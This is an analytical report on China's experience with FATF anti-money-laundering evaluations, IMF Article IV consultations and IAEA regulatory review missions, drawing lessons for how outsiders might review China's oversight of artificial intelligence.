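# China's Record in International Peer Review and What It Suggests for Reviewing Chinese AI Oversight

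## How does peer review differ from inspection?

In an international peer review, experts from other states or an international body assess a state's laws, policies or regulators against a shared standard, then issue findings and recommendations. In an international inspection, outside officials use a right of access to particular sites, materials or records to check whether a state has met a specific obligation. China has hosted reviews of its money laundering controls, economic policy and nuclear regulator, and many of the critical reports are public. It has also admitted some inspectors and refused others.

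That record is relevant to whether China would let outsiders examine how it supervises artificial intelligence. No one has yet reviewed China's AI regulators in this way, so any answer has to rely on analogies with other fields. Drawing those analogies well requires understanding what China agreed to in each field.

Three organisations run the reviews most relevant to this report. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Japan's Ministry of Finance traces it to a summit in July 1989, when the major developed countries wanted to target the money behind the drug trade. The FATF lists China as a member, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its Recommendations.

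The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble. It also monitors and advises all 191 of its members, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and the Upcoming Review* (2026) explains. The IMF regularly reviews each member's economy, usually every year. This review is called the Article IV consultation, after the article of the IMF's founding treaty that requires it.

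The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards for nuclear power and other uses of radiation. It sends teams to review national nuclear regulators, and counts 149 of these Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) missions between 2006 and 2024. Separately, it sends inspectors to check that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use, work it calls safeguards.

### What each is meant to find out

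The usual definition of peer review comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that runs dozens of such reviews a year. Pagani's *Peer Review*, a study written with help from the OECD's lawyers, described the practice as the systematic examination of one state's performance by other states, meant to help it make better policy, adopt good practices and meet established standards. Conzelmann's *Peer reviews* (2023) distinguished two ways this might work. Officials may learn by comparing themselves with their peers, or the peers and the public may press a laggard to change. The public can apply pressure only if the results are published, which is one reason to note which results are published and by whom.

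Economic surveillance belongs with peer review. In the IMF's *Guidance Note for Article IV Consultations* (2012), surveillance means continuous monitoring of members' economic and financial policies and their effects on stability at home and abroad. IMF staff, rather than officials from other governments, hold the discussions and write the report, but the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries, then considers it. The IMF lists "a peer-review mechanism" among the things the process relies on.

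Inspectors have a narrower task than peer reviewers. They use their own counts, samples and seals to try to establish whether the nuclear material a government declared is still in storage, and in the declared quantity. They don't need to judge whether the country has a good nuclear law.

Peer review and inspection are very different jobs, even when both take outsiders to the same kind of building. In July 2010, on the first IRRS mission to China, a team of 22 spent almost two weeks reviewing the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), the country's nuclear safety regulator. When the team finished, the IAEA (2010) described the mission as a peer review and added, "It is not an inspection, nor an audit." The IAEA's *Safety Experts Review U.S. Nuclear Safety Regulations* (2010) used almost the same words about a review of the American regulator that ended that October, so the phrase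 was not a special concession to Beijing.

According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China* (2010), the team visited sites including the Qinshan nuclear power plant, a fuel factory and a hospital to watch the NNSA's own inspectors at work, because it was reviewing the regulator. For example, the NNSA and the health ministry both had legal duties over workers' exposure to radiation, and the reviewers worried that unclear roles could leave some requirements unenforced. They did not try to find out whether any particular worker had received too high a dose.

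### Five features of any regime

A regime's name is a poor guide to how much it demands of a state. Five questions are a better guide for both reviews and inspections, and the later sections use them to describe each regime.

1. Must the state agree to each visit? An IRRS mission begins only when a government formally asks for one, usually two to three years ahead. A member of the FATF, by contrast, consents by joining. The assembly of members (the Plenary) decides the order of evaluations. Under the procedures that the FATF (2022) drew up for its current round, and has since amended, assessors can complete a report without the country's contribution if it misses its deadlines and postponement is impracticable. Inspection treaties often work on the same principle: a state accepts the obligation once and owes access afterwards.

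2. What standard do the outsiders apply? FATF assessors have 40 Recommendations on laws and institutions and 11 outcomes that a working system ought to achieve, which the FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* (2022) sets out. IRRS teams use the IAEA's safety standards. IMF staff have the loosest yardstick, since they must judge whether a country's policies serve economic stability, and economists disagree about that. An inspector compares what is on the site with a particular promise or declaration.

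3. What may they see? IRRS reviewers read documents, interview officials and observe the regulator at work. The host can ask to leave out an agency or a type of facility if it gives a reason, and the mission of 2010 did not cover transport, medical exposure or nuclear security. FATF assessors can ask for documents and data, but the country may redact them. An inspector's access depends on what the state has already signed, which may still exclude a good deal.

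4. Who controls publication? The FATF publishes every mutual evaluation, its name for a peer review of a country's anti-money-laundering system. The IMF needs the member's consent, and the IMF's *Transparency Policy Information Sheet for Country Authorities* calls publication "voluntary but presumed". A government that consents cannot have a passage removed merely because it is politically awkward. The IAEA gives its report to the host and encourages the host to make it public.

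5. What follows from a bad result? Often nothing formal. The OECD (2011), describing its reviews of members' foreign aid, stated that no sanctions follow if a country ignores the recommendations. *Peer review and compliance with international anticorruption norms* (2021), a journal article on the OECD's work against bribery, makes the same point about peer reviews in general. The FATF is the great exception. The FATF (2022) gives countries three years to deal with the deficiencies that assessors find. After that it can send a high-level mission, declare publicly that a member falls short and, in the end, consider suspending it. As for inspections, the IAEA's governing board can report a breach of safeguards obligations to the UN Security Council.

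These answers don't neatly match the words "review" and "inspection". A mutual evaluation is about as compulsory as many inspections, and a bad result can harm a country more than an inspector's complaint would. It is still a review, because the assessors judge whether a system of laws, banks, police and courts works, and have no right to examine a particular bank's books. An IRRS mission is mild in almost every respect. We would therefore draw rather different conclusions about what China will tolerate depending on whether it accepts mutual evaluations, IRRS missions or both.

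### Why governments find review easier to accept

Sovereignty here means a government's claim to the final say over what happens on its territory. Inspection directly weakens that claim, because foreign officials enter a specific site to get other states proof that the host has not cheated. A host that refuses them entry looks guilty even if its reason has nothing to do with cheating, such as protecting an unrelated military secret.

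Peer review mostly avoids this because the reviewers recommend and the government decides. The IAEA (2025), reporting on its most recent mission to China, said that such missions recognise each country's own responsibility for nuclear safety. Nobody has to suspect the host of anything, and the host may even improve its reputation just by inviting reviewers, before anyone has read the findings. The same mission's team described China's invitation as a sign of openness and transparency.

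Reciprocity helps too. The FATF expects its members to supply assessors for evaluations of other countries, so officials who face hard questions one year may be assessing another country the next. The IAEA team in China in 2025 had regulators from 17 countries, including the United States, Russia and Pakistan. Such a group is harder to present as one rival's attempt to pry, particularly since the United States has hosted the same kind of mission.

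A host can also respond to a review's findings. An IRRS team shows its draft to the host, which can comment and correct factual errors. IMF staff, by contrast, do not negotiate their reports, but the IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) lets a government that objects to the staff's view publish a statement alongside the report. A state can therefore accept the process while rejecting the conclusions, which would be much harder after an inspector had found undeclared uranium.

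This argument fits IRRS missions very well and the FATF rather badly. The FATF can ask its members to have their banks take extra care with a listed country's business, and a finance minister facing that prospect is unlikely to think of the evaluation as friendly advice. The FATF can also suspend members, as it did Russia in February 2023, although the cause was the war in Ukraine and not a bad evaluation. Governments submit to the FATF at least partly because staying outside is expensive, so the small loss of sovereignty can't be the whole explanation.

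### What reviewers cannot see for themselves

Peer review is easier for a country to accept than inspection, but it makes the reviewers depend on the host. Before an IRRS mission, the country assesses itself against the IAEA's standards, which usually takes more than nine months, and sends the results to the team two months ahead. The mission lasts between 9 and 15 days. In 2025, a team of 24 had 12 days to review a regulator that supervised 59 operating reactors and 32 under construction, as well as hospitals, research reactors and waste sites. A team of that size can learn whether procedures exist, whether they match the standards and whether the staff understand them, but it is unlikely to find a forged safety record that someone has carefully hidden.

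The FATF partly remedies this by putting the burden of proof on the country. The FATF's *More about mutual evaluations* states that a country "is only deemed compliant if it can prove this to the other members". Missing statistics or an evasive answer should therefore lower its ratings. This is better than taking the country's word, but it works less well when a country presents false evidence than when it has none.

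IMF staff want to be trusted advisers to whom finance ministries speak frankly, which requires keeping some conversations confidential. They also want the public to believe them as a watchdog, which gives them a reason to publish. The IMF's disclosure rules are a compromise between these aims.

Inspectors also depend on their hosts. They mostly visit sites that the state has declared, and they need visas, escorts and working equipment. Unlike peer reviewers, however, they can take their own measurements on site, and if the state refuses to let them in, they can report the refusal as evidence. When a host declines to discuss a subject with peer reviewers, they may only be able to note the narrower scope in the opening pages of their report.

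### The same distinction in AI

Peer reviewers of AI oversight would ask whether the regulator has the legal powers, staff and tests it needs, and whether it acts when a developer breaks the rules. An inspector at a data centre would check which chips are there and what they are running. Checking a model is a separate task, which might require running tests on it or getting access to its weights, the numbers produced by training that someone could copy and use to run the model elsewhere. A regulator with excellent procedures could pass its review while a company trained a dangerous system in a building the regulator did not know about. But access to the building or the weights could expose commercial and military secrets that reviewers do not need to see when they interview officials and read the regulator's files.

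## What did China accept when its anti-money-laundering system was evaluated?

When China joined the FATF in 2007, it accepted mutual evaluations that it could not decline or keep private. The evaluation with the fullest public record began with a visit in July 2018, and the FATF adopted the report in February 2019. The assessors rated China's results "low", the worst rating available, on four of 11 outcomes, and "high" on none. In their published reply, Chinese officials listed reforms and did not contest any of these ratings. In November 2024, the legislature passed a much broader anti-money-laundering law.

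### How an evaluation proceeds

The FATF has changed the details from one round of evaluations to the next, but the order of events is stable.

1. The country describes its laws and institutions against the 40 Recommendations. It also gathers evidence of results, such as statistics, court cases and its own assessment of where the risks lie.
2. The assessors visit. They question officials, police and prosecutors, as well as the banks and other businesses that have to apply the rules.
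3. The assessors draft a report with ratings. The country comments, sends further evidence and meets them to argue over whatever is still in dispute. Experts from outside the team check that the ratings are consistent with those of other countries.
4. The Plenary debates the most contested points and adopts the report, with changes if members agree on them.
5. The FATF publishes the report.
6. The country reports back on what it has fixed and can ask for better ratings.

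An evaluated country has the most influence while the assessors are drafting. It can correct errors, supply a missing statistic or show that the assessors misread a law, any of which may raise a rating. At the Plenary its delegates can speak and other delegations can support them, so a large member with allies probably has more influence than a small one. But the country's objection alone can't stop the Plenary from adopting the report. The drafts and negotiations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any of China's ratings improved between the first draft and the last.

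Reforms can also come too late to affect the ratings. The assessors rated China's system as it stood during their visit, although they accepted later evidence about that period. China could therefore cite in its reply a law it passed in October 2018, four months before the report was adopted, but the law could not improve its ratings.

### What the grey list threatens

"Grey list" is the informal name for the FATF's list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. A listed government commits to an action plan with deadlines. Foreign banks tend to ask more questions about its companies' payments, which makes business slower and more expensive. The FATF keeps a separate blacklist for the worst cases and calls on all countries to protect themselves from the risks those jurisdictions pose.

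Leaving the grey list involves another visit. The Plenary removed Algeria and Namibia in June 2026 after successful visits to both (FATF, 2026). Large economies that belong to the FATF can also be listed. Türkiye was on the list from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025, and both are members of the FATF and the G20.

### The visit and the ratings

The IMF led China's evaluation, as it does for some countries by arrangement with the FATF. According to the IMF's *People's Republic of China Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes* (2019), Ian Carrington of the IMF headed a team of nine that included two others from the IMF. The remaining members were a New Zealand police officer, a Portuguese prosecutor, two consultants, and officials from the FATF's secretariat and the Eurasian Group, a regional body to which China belongs. The IMF also used this 2019 summary as background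 for its regular consultation with China.

The nine assessors were in China from 9 to 27 July 2018 and interviewed more than 900 people from over 100 institutions. The evaluation did not cover Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan.

The effectiveness ratings run from high through substantial and moderate to low. China received three substantial ratings, four moderate and four low:

| Rating | Outcomes |
|---|---|
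| Substantial | Understanding risk and coordinating policy; confiscating criminal proceeds; investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing |
| Moderate | International cooperation; supervision; use of financial intelligence; investigating and prosecuting money laundering |
| Low | Preventive measures by banks and other businesses; transparency of company ownership; preventing terrorist financing and freezing terrorists' assets; financial sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction |

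On technical compliance, China was compliant with seven Recommendations, largely compliant with 15, partially compliant with 12 and non-compliant with six. It was compliant on national coordination, confiscation and investigators' powers. The six non-compliant ratings concerned weapons-related sanctions, the ownership of companies and trusts, and businesses outside finance.

China's results were roughly what one would expect of a strong state with a large police force. It did well at tasks that officials could carry out themselves, but badly where the standard required estate agents to question their customers or required someone to record who really owned a company.

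### The harshest findings

Every FATF member must have a financial intelligence unit, an office that receives reports of suspicious transactions, analyses them and passes leads to the police. China divided this work among a monitoring centre, a bureau of the People's Bank of China (the central bank) and the central bank's 36 provincial branches. Each kept its own database and none had access to all the data, so an analyst in one province could miss the part of a scheme that took place in another.

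The FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the People's Republic of China* (2019) also describes the unit's independence as "potentially undermined". A provincial branch's president had to sign before the branch could send intelligence to the police, and the assessors wanted China to abolish that requirement. A branch president has other duties and local relationships, and might hold back a file about an important bank or a well-connected official. The assessors did not report that any president had done so.

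The FATF was blunter about businesses outside finance. Lawyers, accountants, estate agents and dealers in precious metals can all help criminals launder money, so the FATF expects them to check customers and report suspicions. In China they generally did not, and the FATF called their reports "virtually non-existent". The central bank had done little work on these sectors and had never penalised any of these businesses, or any online lender, for breaking anti-money-laundering rules.

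Even for banks, the penalties were little deterrent. The central bank's penalties for breaches of these rules averaged about RMB 41 million (some $6 million) a year, while the banks held assets of about RMB 252 trillion.

Another gap concerned China's own officials. Banks everywhere are supposed to take extra care with politically exposed persons, meaning people in prominent public positions, because they have more opportunity to take bribes. China applied this rule only to foreign officials. The assessors considered the omission especially significant because corruption was a major source of dirty money in China and state-owned enterprises dominated the economy. They did not name any official or examine any official's account, but few foreign reviewers get to publish a criticism that so closely concerns Communist Party personnel.

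### Where the two sides disagreed

Most of China's money laundering convictions came under Article 312 of its Criminal Law, which covers both concealing the proceeds of crime and receiving stolen property. Prosecutors could use it to charge a man who knowingly buys a stolen motorcycle or one who moves a drug gang's profits through a chain of companies, though most people would call only the second laundering.

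Chinese officials maintained that buying or otherwise acquiring dishonestly obtained property was itself a form of laundering. The assessors wanted to count such cases separately, but the conviction data did not allow it. They therefore could not establish how many launderers China was catching, and they recorded this as an obstacle to judging the outcome, which they rated moderate. The disagreement was partly about legal definitions, since many countries' laundering offences do cover acquiring criminal property, and partly about how to interpret the conviction figures. A large total of Article 312 convictions might reflect a vigorous campaign against laundering, or many cases of people buying stolen goods such as motorcycles.

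A related gap was that China did not treat laundering the proceeds of one's own offence as a separate crime. Courts sentenced offenders for the original crime, on the principle that a serious offence absorbs a lesser one. The police also concentrated on the original crime. They used financial records well to solve frauds and drug cases, but seldom traced money to professional launderers who had taken no part in those crimes. Laundering prosecutions mostly involved the offender's family and close associates.

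The FATF requires countries to freeze the assets of people and organisations that the UN Security Council lists in connection with weapons programmes. China had taken measures on North Korea beyond what the FATF standard covers, but on Iran its officials gave the assessors too little information to establish that it was applying any of the UN's financial sanctions. The standard covers only UN sanctions, so American sanctions were not at issue, although the United States had left the Iran nuclear deal two months earlier.

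China may have had little evidence to show, or may not have wanted to show it. Either way, the burden of proof was on China, so the assessors recorded that they had not seen evidence and rated China accordingly.

The sanctions system had wider faults too. China did not prohibit everyone in the country from dealing with a listed person, because the central bank's notice was aimed mainly at financial firms. Some kinds of assets fell outside the freezing powers, and foreign designations took effect too slowly. These faults account for two of the four low ratings.

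The assessors seem to have pressed less hard on terrorism. Their account of the threat relied on China's own count of 75 incidents and 545 deaths between 2011 and 2016, with Xinjiang as the main area of conflict. They gave China a "substantial" rating for investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing, partly because prosecutions and convictions had risen under a 2015 counter-terrorism law. The FATF judges this outcome by whether a state pursues terrorist financing in line with its risks. Assessors do not retry the cases, so a state that defined terrorism too widely could score well for the wrong reasons.

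### China's reply

The authorities' response takes up about a page of the IMF's summary. The authorities first commit to a strong system and briefly summarise the assessors' findings. They then list six items, mostly reforms dated between the assessors' visit and the adoption of the report. The items include a law on legal assistance to other countries, rules for internet finance companies, risk guidelines for financial firms and a new computer system for analysing suspicious transactions. The authorities do not call any rating unfair or the assessors biased.

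The authorities' account is cooperative in tone but selective. They said that the report recognised "a strong understanding of the ML/TF risks" (money laundering and terrorist financing). The assessors had praised officials' strong understanding of the contents of China's national risk assessment, which the government had finished just before the visit. But they thought that the risk assessment itself paid too little attention to how criminals launder money, and that the central bank's understanding of risk was inadequate overall. China did receive a "substantial" rating on this outcome, so the authorities' claim isn't false, but it leaves out these criticisms.

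The omissions matter more. The authorities conceded that China should strengthen its use of financial intelligence and its international cooperation, "etc.", but did not name any of the four areas rated low. The listed reforms for financial and internet firms relate to one of these areas, preventive measures, but no reform would make lawyers or estate agents report anything. None addresses the other three areas, which are company ownership, the freezing of terrorists' assets and weapons-related sanctions. The authorities also promised better sharing of intelligence within the unit, but did not mention the branch presidents' signatures.

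Officials were more direct inside China. On 9 October 2018, more than four months before the FATF adopted the report, the central bank and the other financial regulators held a national conference where they released the assessment's key findings and demanded better compliance from financial firms. They seem to have already been using the foreign criticism to put pressure on Chinese banks.

China chose to let the IMF publish a summary in June 2019 that repeated the FATF report's ratings and criticism and ended with China's reply. This is better evidence of Chinese openness than the FATF's publication of the report, which shows little because China had no veto over it.

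China also had reason to avoid a quarrel, because Liu Xiangmin, a Chinese central bank official, was due to begin a one-year term as FATF president that July. Attacking the assessors would have made the start of his term awkward. Members had settled the presidency before they adopted the report, so it was not a reward for taking criticism well.

### How close China came to the grey list

Under that round's rules, a country that met any one of four tests entered the review that can lead to the grey list. China came close to meeting each test but met none.

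| Test | Enough for a grey-list review | China in 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant | 20 | 18 |
| The same ratings among six core Recommendations | 3 | 2 |
| Outcomes rated moderate or low, at least two of them low | 9 | 8 |
| Outcomes rated low | 6 | 4 |

The six core Recommendations cover the laundering and terrorist financing offences, terrorism-related sanctions, customer checks, record-keeping and suspicious transaction reports. China was only partially compliant on the laundering offence and the sanctions. It would have met a test if the assessors had also marked it down on customer checks, or had given a moderate rating to any one of the three outcomes they rated substantial.

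There is no public evidence that anyone changed a rating to keep China from being listed, and its results could have fallen where they did by chance. But both China and the other members had possible motives. China would certainly have known the thresholds and had every reason to fight hardest over the ratings closest to them, and members could have decided that listing the world's second-largest economy wasn't worth the trouble. Meeting a test would also have started an observation period, in which China could have fixed enough to avoid listing.

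The near miss shows that China had something real to lose. Its ratings were easily bad enough for "enhanced follow-up", which requires a country to report to the FATF more often than one with good results. In October 2024 the FATF rewrote its criteria to focus the grey-list process more on its own members, rich countries and countries with large financial sectors. China is an FATF member and has a large financial sector.

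### Follow-up from 2020 to 2022

The FATF published follow-up reports on China in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They covered technical compliance, so China could raise its ratings in that area by improving a law or regulation. The effectiveness ratings from the 2019 assessment did not change.

In 2020, the FATF declined to raise China's partially compliant rating on Recommendation 29, which concerns the financial intelligence unit. China's reply had promised progress on this subject, among others. The refusal is modest but good evidence that follow-up involved some scrutiny, even in a year when a Chinese official was FATF president until the end of June.

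By the end of 2022 the totals had nevertheless changed a good deal:

| Technical compliance rating | 2019 | After the 2022 follow-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compliant | 7 | 9 |
| Largely compliant | 15 | 22 |
| Partially compliant | 12 | 3 |
| Non-compliant | 6 | 6 |

Nine of the 12 partial ratings had gone up. The 12 included ratings for the laundering offence, charities, wire transfers, internal controls at financial firms, penalties, and help to other countries in freezing and confiscating assets. Regulators can fix many such faults by issuing a rule or a notice, which is the quickest kind of fix.

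The six non-compliant ratings did not change. China still had no adequate system for weapons-related sanctions, for company and trust ownership, or for the duties and supervision of businesses outside finance. Most of this needed a new legal basis. Three and a half years after a harsh report, China had made little progress on these gaps, though it had fixed most of the measures that were already partly in place.

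### The law of 2025

The revised Anti-Money Laundering Law, which took effect on 1 January 2025, addresses the gaps with provisions that correspond closely to what the assessors asked for in 2019. It places duties on estate agents, law and accounting firms, dealers in precious metals and some other businesses when they carry out certain transactions. It also provides for an information system on beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. Everyone in China, not only financial firms, must now apply the restrictions on people and organisations on the official sanctions lists.

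The law also contains a limit that bears on the later question of inspection. If a foreign government demands customer records or an asset freeze directly from a financial institution in China, without observing reciprocity and consultation, the institution may not comply on its own authority and must report the demand to the Chinese regulator. So although the law brings China closer to an international standard, outsiders can get bank records only through the Chinese state.

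### Which reforms did the FATF cause?

When the FATF raises a rating, it confirms that a law now meets the standard but does not establish why the country changed it. The evaluation probably had little influence on several of the reforms that China listed in its reply.

The law on international legal assistance, which covers evidence, confiscated assets and foreign courts, is the clearest case. The legislature passed it on 26 October 2018, three months after the assessors left, but had begun considering it in 2017. China also had its own use for the law, because it wanted other countries' help in recovering money from corrupt officials who had fled abroad.

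The rules for online lenders arrived in September 2018, after many of these lenders had collapsed that summer and left savers angry, and any government would have wanted tighter control. The special operations against drugs, underground banks and organised crime resembled a national campaign against gangs that had begun that January, before the assessors arrived. Even the register of beneficial owners was already being prepared when they visited.

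The case for the FATF's influence is stronger for rules that had few supporters at home. Estate agents and lawyers were not asking for new paperwork, and a general duty to freeze the assets of people on a UN list solves no pressing problem for a Chinese province. China left these gaps open for years and closed them after the FATF had rated it non-compliant, with another evaluation approaching. The government also had domestic reasons to act, because it was worried about telephone fraud, online gambling and money leaving the country. The FATF probably determined much of the content of the 2025 law and some of its timing, while these domestic concerns made the law easier to pass.

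Self-laundering is an intermediate case. An amendment to the Criminal Law made it an offence from March 2021, closing a gap the assessors had identified. The amendment also gave prosecutors another charge to bring against corrupt officials, which the leadership wanted anyway.

### Where the fifth round stands

China's next evaluation is under way. The FATF's *Global Assessment Calendar* lists possible dates of June 2026 for the assessors' visit and February 2027 for the Plenary discussion. These are only plans, so the calendar doesn't show whether the visit took place.

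Chinese official statements suggest that they did. On 1 August 2026 the central bank included the evaluation among its tasks for the rest of the year, according to 第一财经's *中国人民银行召开2026年下半年工作会议* (2026), a news report on its half-yearly meeting. On 3 November its governor, Pan Gongsheng, presented the government's annual report on finance to the legislature. 每日经济新闻's *国务院关于金融工作情况的报告* (2026) lists the evaluation's tasks for the current stage as complete. 界面's *国务院关于金融工作情况的报告* (2026) quotes the plan to consult and deliberate on the evaluation report in the next stage.

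In the FATF's sequence, a country negotiates over a draft only after the visit, so the assessors probably visited between June and early November. Later in November, 齐 (2026), in *央行反洗钱局：推动反洗钱落地见效，聚焦风险突出重点领域*, quoted a central bank official who described 2026 as the year when preparations for the evaluation entered their final sprint. This makes the timing slightly less clear, but the description covers the whole year and is compatible with a summer visit. None of these statements gives a date for the visit, so it is very likely but not confirmed.

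The new report will be the first full test of the 2025 law. If the assessors came in June 2026, the law had been in force for about 18 months, which is long enough for China to show that the rules exist, but perhaps not that thousands of estate agents and law firms follow them. Technical compliance should improve considerably. Effectiveness is harder to predict, and the low ratings in 2019 mostly concerned things that take years to change.

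### The United States under the same test

The United States went through the same round slightly earlier. The assessors visited in March 2026, and the Plenary had scheduled its discussion for October (FATF, 2026). The United States again did badly on company ownership. *FATF US evaluation 2026*, a commentary on offshore finance (Pycraft, 2026), reported that the country received a low rating for transparency and went into enhanced follow-up.

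The United States had also received a low rating on ownership in its previous evaluation, in 2016. It was rated non-compliant with the legal requirement on company ownership and with all three Recommendations about businesses outside finance, which China would also fail three years later. Congress later passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, and the FATF raised the US rating on the ownership requirement. In 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting.

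The two countries' ratings aren't strictly comparable, because the FATF evaluated China in 2019 under an older methodology. Still, the overlap makes it difficult to dismiss China's low ratings as a Western judgement on a rival. A Chinese official defending the next report at home can point out that the FATF gave the United States the same rating for the same failing.

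## What does China accept and dispute in its annual IMF consultations?

China can block publication of an IMF staff report, although it has no such power over a critical FATF evaluation. It has consented to the IMF's publication after every consultation since 2010. In the latest report, staff judged the renminbi, China's currency, to be undervalued by about 16%, put government debt far above the official figure and estimated that industrial policy was making the economy smaller. Chinese officials disputed all three findings in the same volume.

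### From visit to publication

Article IV requires every IMF member to consult with the Fund on request and to supply the information it needs for surveillance. The People's Republic accepted that duty when it took over China's seat in 1980, so it does not decide each year whether to invite reviewers, unlike with an IRRS mission. Officials could still make a visit nearly useless by withholding figures or declining meetings.

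The 2025 consultation followed the usual sequence. The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) lists a team of 14, including the IMF's two permanent representatives in China. The team held discussions in Beijing and Shanghai from 1 to 10 December 2025. It met officials, company representatives and academics (IMF, 2025). Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, joined the team and met Premier Li Qiang, the central bank governor and the ministers of finance and commerce.

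IMF staff give their preliminary conclusions before they leave China. According to the IMF's *2025 China Article IV Consultation Press Conference* (2025), they raised their growth forecasts to 5% for 2025 and 4.5% for 2026. In their English-language headlines, the state news agency Xinhua led with the higher forecast in *IMF revises up China growth forecast for 2025 on policy support* (2025), while the Chinese business news organisation Caixin gave equal weight to the IMF's criticism in *IMF Raises China Growth Forecast, Urges ‘More Forceful’ Property-Sector Intervention* (2025).

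IMF staff finished their report on 28 January 2026, and the Executive Board discussed it on 13 February. On 18 February the IMF (2026) announced the Board's conclusions and said that China had consented to publication of the staff report. The report's web page (IMF, *People’s Republic of China*, 2026) also has a Chinese version, so readers in China do not have to rely on the official summary.

### Where the Board comes in

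The Board makes the consultation resemble peer review. Most of its 25 directors represent groups of countries, but a few large members, including China, have their own. After the directors comment on the staff report, the managing director sums up their views and sends the summary to the government. The summary's wording indicates roughly how many directors held each view. In February 2026, for example, "many" directors welcomed China's commitment to the multilateral trading system, and "a few" also praised its work on debt and climate.

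Unlike FATF members, who can change ratings, IMF directors leave the staff report as the staff's own judgement. In 2026, staff published a numerical estimate of the renminbi's undervaluation, but the Board gave no estimate in its summary and called only for "greater exchange rate flexibility". The member governments endorsed the general direction of the advice without committing themselves to the finding that China disputed most strongly.

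Two people from the office of China's executive director at the IMF, Zhengxin Zhang, attended the official meetings in December. Zhang then gave the Board a seven-page statement, which the IMF published with the report. In it, Zhang thanks the staff for their "professionalism and hard work" but contradicts them on several subjects.

Chinese officials also hold senior posts at the IMF. *IMF Deputy Managing Director Li Bo to step down* (2026), a Xinhua report, describes Georgieva's proposal that Liao Min, a Chinese vice minister of finance, succeed Li on 1 December 2026. There is no sign that Li's presence softened the staff's conclusions, which grew harsher towards the end of his term. But having an official in such a senior post makes it harder for Beijing to dismiss the IMF as a body where it has no say.

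### The exchange rate and the missing consultations

The longest dispute between China and the IMF concerns the renminbi. From the mid-1990s until July 2005, China held it close to 8.3 to the dollar. American politicians complained that this made Chinese exports unfairly cheap, and American officials accused the IMF of neglecting its duty to monitor exchange rates. China let the currency rise slowly after July 2005, but its current account surplus (roughly what a country earns from trade and foreign investments minus what it pays out) still reached about 10% of GDP in 2007.

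In June 2007 the Executive Board replaced its 1977 surveillance rules over China's objections. Under the old rules, members were not to manipulate their exchange rates to gain an unfair advantage, so finding against a country required judging its intentions. The Board added that members should avoid exchange rate policies that cause external instability, whatever their purpose. It also directed staff to look for "fundamental misalignment", meaning an exchange rate well away from the level justified by the economy's underlying condition.

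The IMF completed no consultation with China in 2007 or 2008. In June 2009 it stopped requiring staff to use the label, and in July the Board concluded its first consultation with China since 2006. The IMF published a summary of that discussion but not the staff report. In 2010 China again allowed the IMF to publish the full report, although staff still considered the renminbi substantially undervalued.

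This sequence suggests that China objected less to the economic judgement than to the formal label, since it soon let the IMF publish much the same judgement in ordinary language. A finding of fundamental misalignment would have given Congress an official basis for tariffs on Chinese goods. But the financial crisis could also explain the timing. From the autumn of 2008 the IMF and its largest members wanted China's help in dealing with it, so they had their own reasons to drop the matter.

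The dispute faded as the surplus shrank. IMF staff described the renminbi as moderately undervalued in 2012 and no longer undervalued in 2015. In October 2016 the IMF added it to the basket of currencies that sets the value of the special drawing right (SDR), the IMF's reserve asset. China had sought that status for years.

### The two sides in 2025

The staff report follows each block of advice with a passage headed "Authorities' Views", in which staff summarise what Chinese officials told them. Readers can compare the staff's advice with these passages and with Zhang's statement.

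| Subject | IMF staff | Chinese authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | Undervalued by 12.1% to 20.7%, with a midpoint of 16.4% | The method is flawed, and China has no need or intention to gain an advantage through depreciation |
| Industrial policy | Costs about 4% of GDP a year and may lower GDP by about 2% | Both estimates are too high, and other countries do the same |
| Stimulus in 2026 | Add 0.8% of GDP to what current plans imply | Policy is already "more proactive" and will stay so |
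| Property | Spend 5% of GDP over three years, mainly on unfinished homes | The market is near its bottom, and further help depends on conditions |
| Government debt in 2024 | 117% of GDP | 68.7% of GDP |

Chinese officials broadly accepted the IMF's near-term forecast and the need to raise consumption and monitor financial risks more closely. They disagreed with the IMF mostly about how serious the problems were and how fast to act.

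#### How staff calculate undervaluation

The renminbi has weakened recently mainly because inflation in China has been close to zero while prices elsewhere have risen. This has made Chinese goods cheaper for foreigners even when the market exchange rate has barely moved. By the IMF staff's measure, China's real exchange rate, which adjusts for prices, fell by about 14% between 2021 and 2025.

IMF staff judge whether China's real exchange rate is too low by starting with the current account surplus. They estimated the surplus at 3.3% of GDP for 2025, or 3.2% after removing the effects of the business cycle. They then used a statistical model to estimate what surplus would suit a country with China's population structure, income and foreign assets, which came to 0.9% of GDP. The gap between 3.2% and 0.9% is 2.3% of GDP. Staff assume that a 1% change in the real exchange rate moves the current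 account by 0.14% of GDP, so they estimate the undervaluation at 2.3 divided by 0.14, or about 16.4%.

Zhang's statement objects to both the model and the 2025 data. It argues that the model covers only the current account and omits investment flows, and that one formula cannot fit every country. It adds that the surplus was temporarily inflated because exporters had rushed to ship goods ahead of American tariffs and foreign export restrictions had held down China's imports. China asked for an updated result once the IMF had finished reviewing the model, to avoid "sending misleading signals".

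The complaint about method has some merit. Two other IMF models, which estimate the exchange rate directly, put the undervaluation at only about 6%, so the estimate depends heavily on whether staff use them or the current account method. The argument about temporary factors looks weaker now, because the surplus has grown. Chinese officials had expected it to fall as those factors faded, and staff had also forecast a slight fall.

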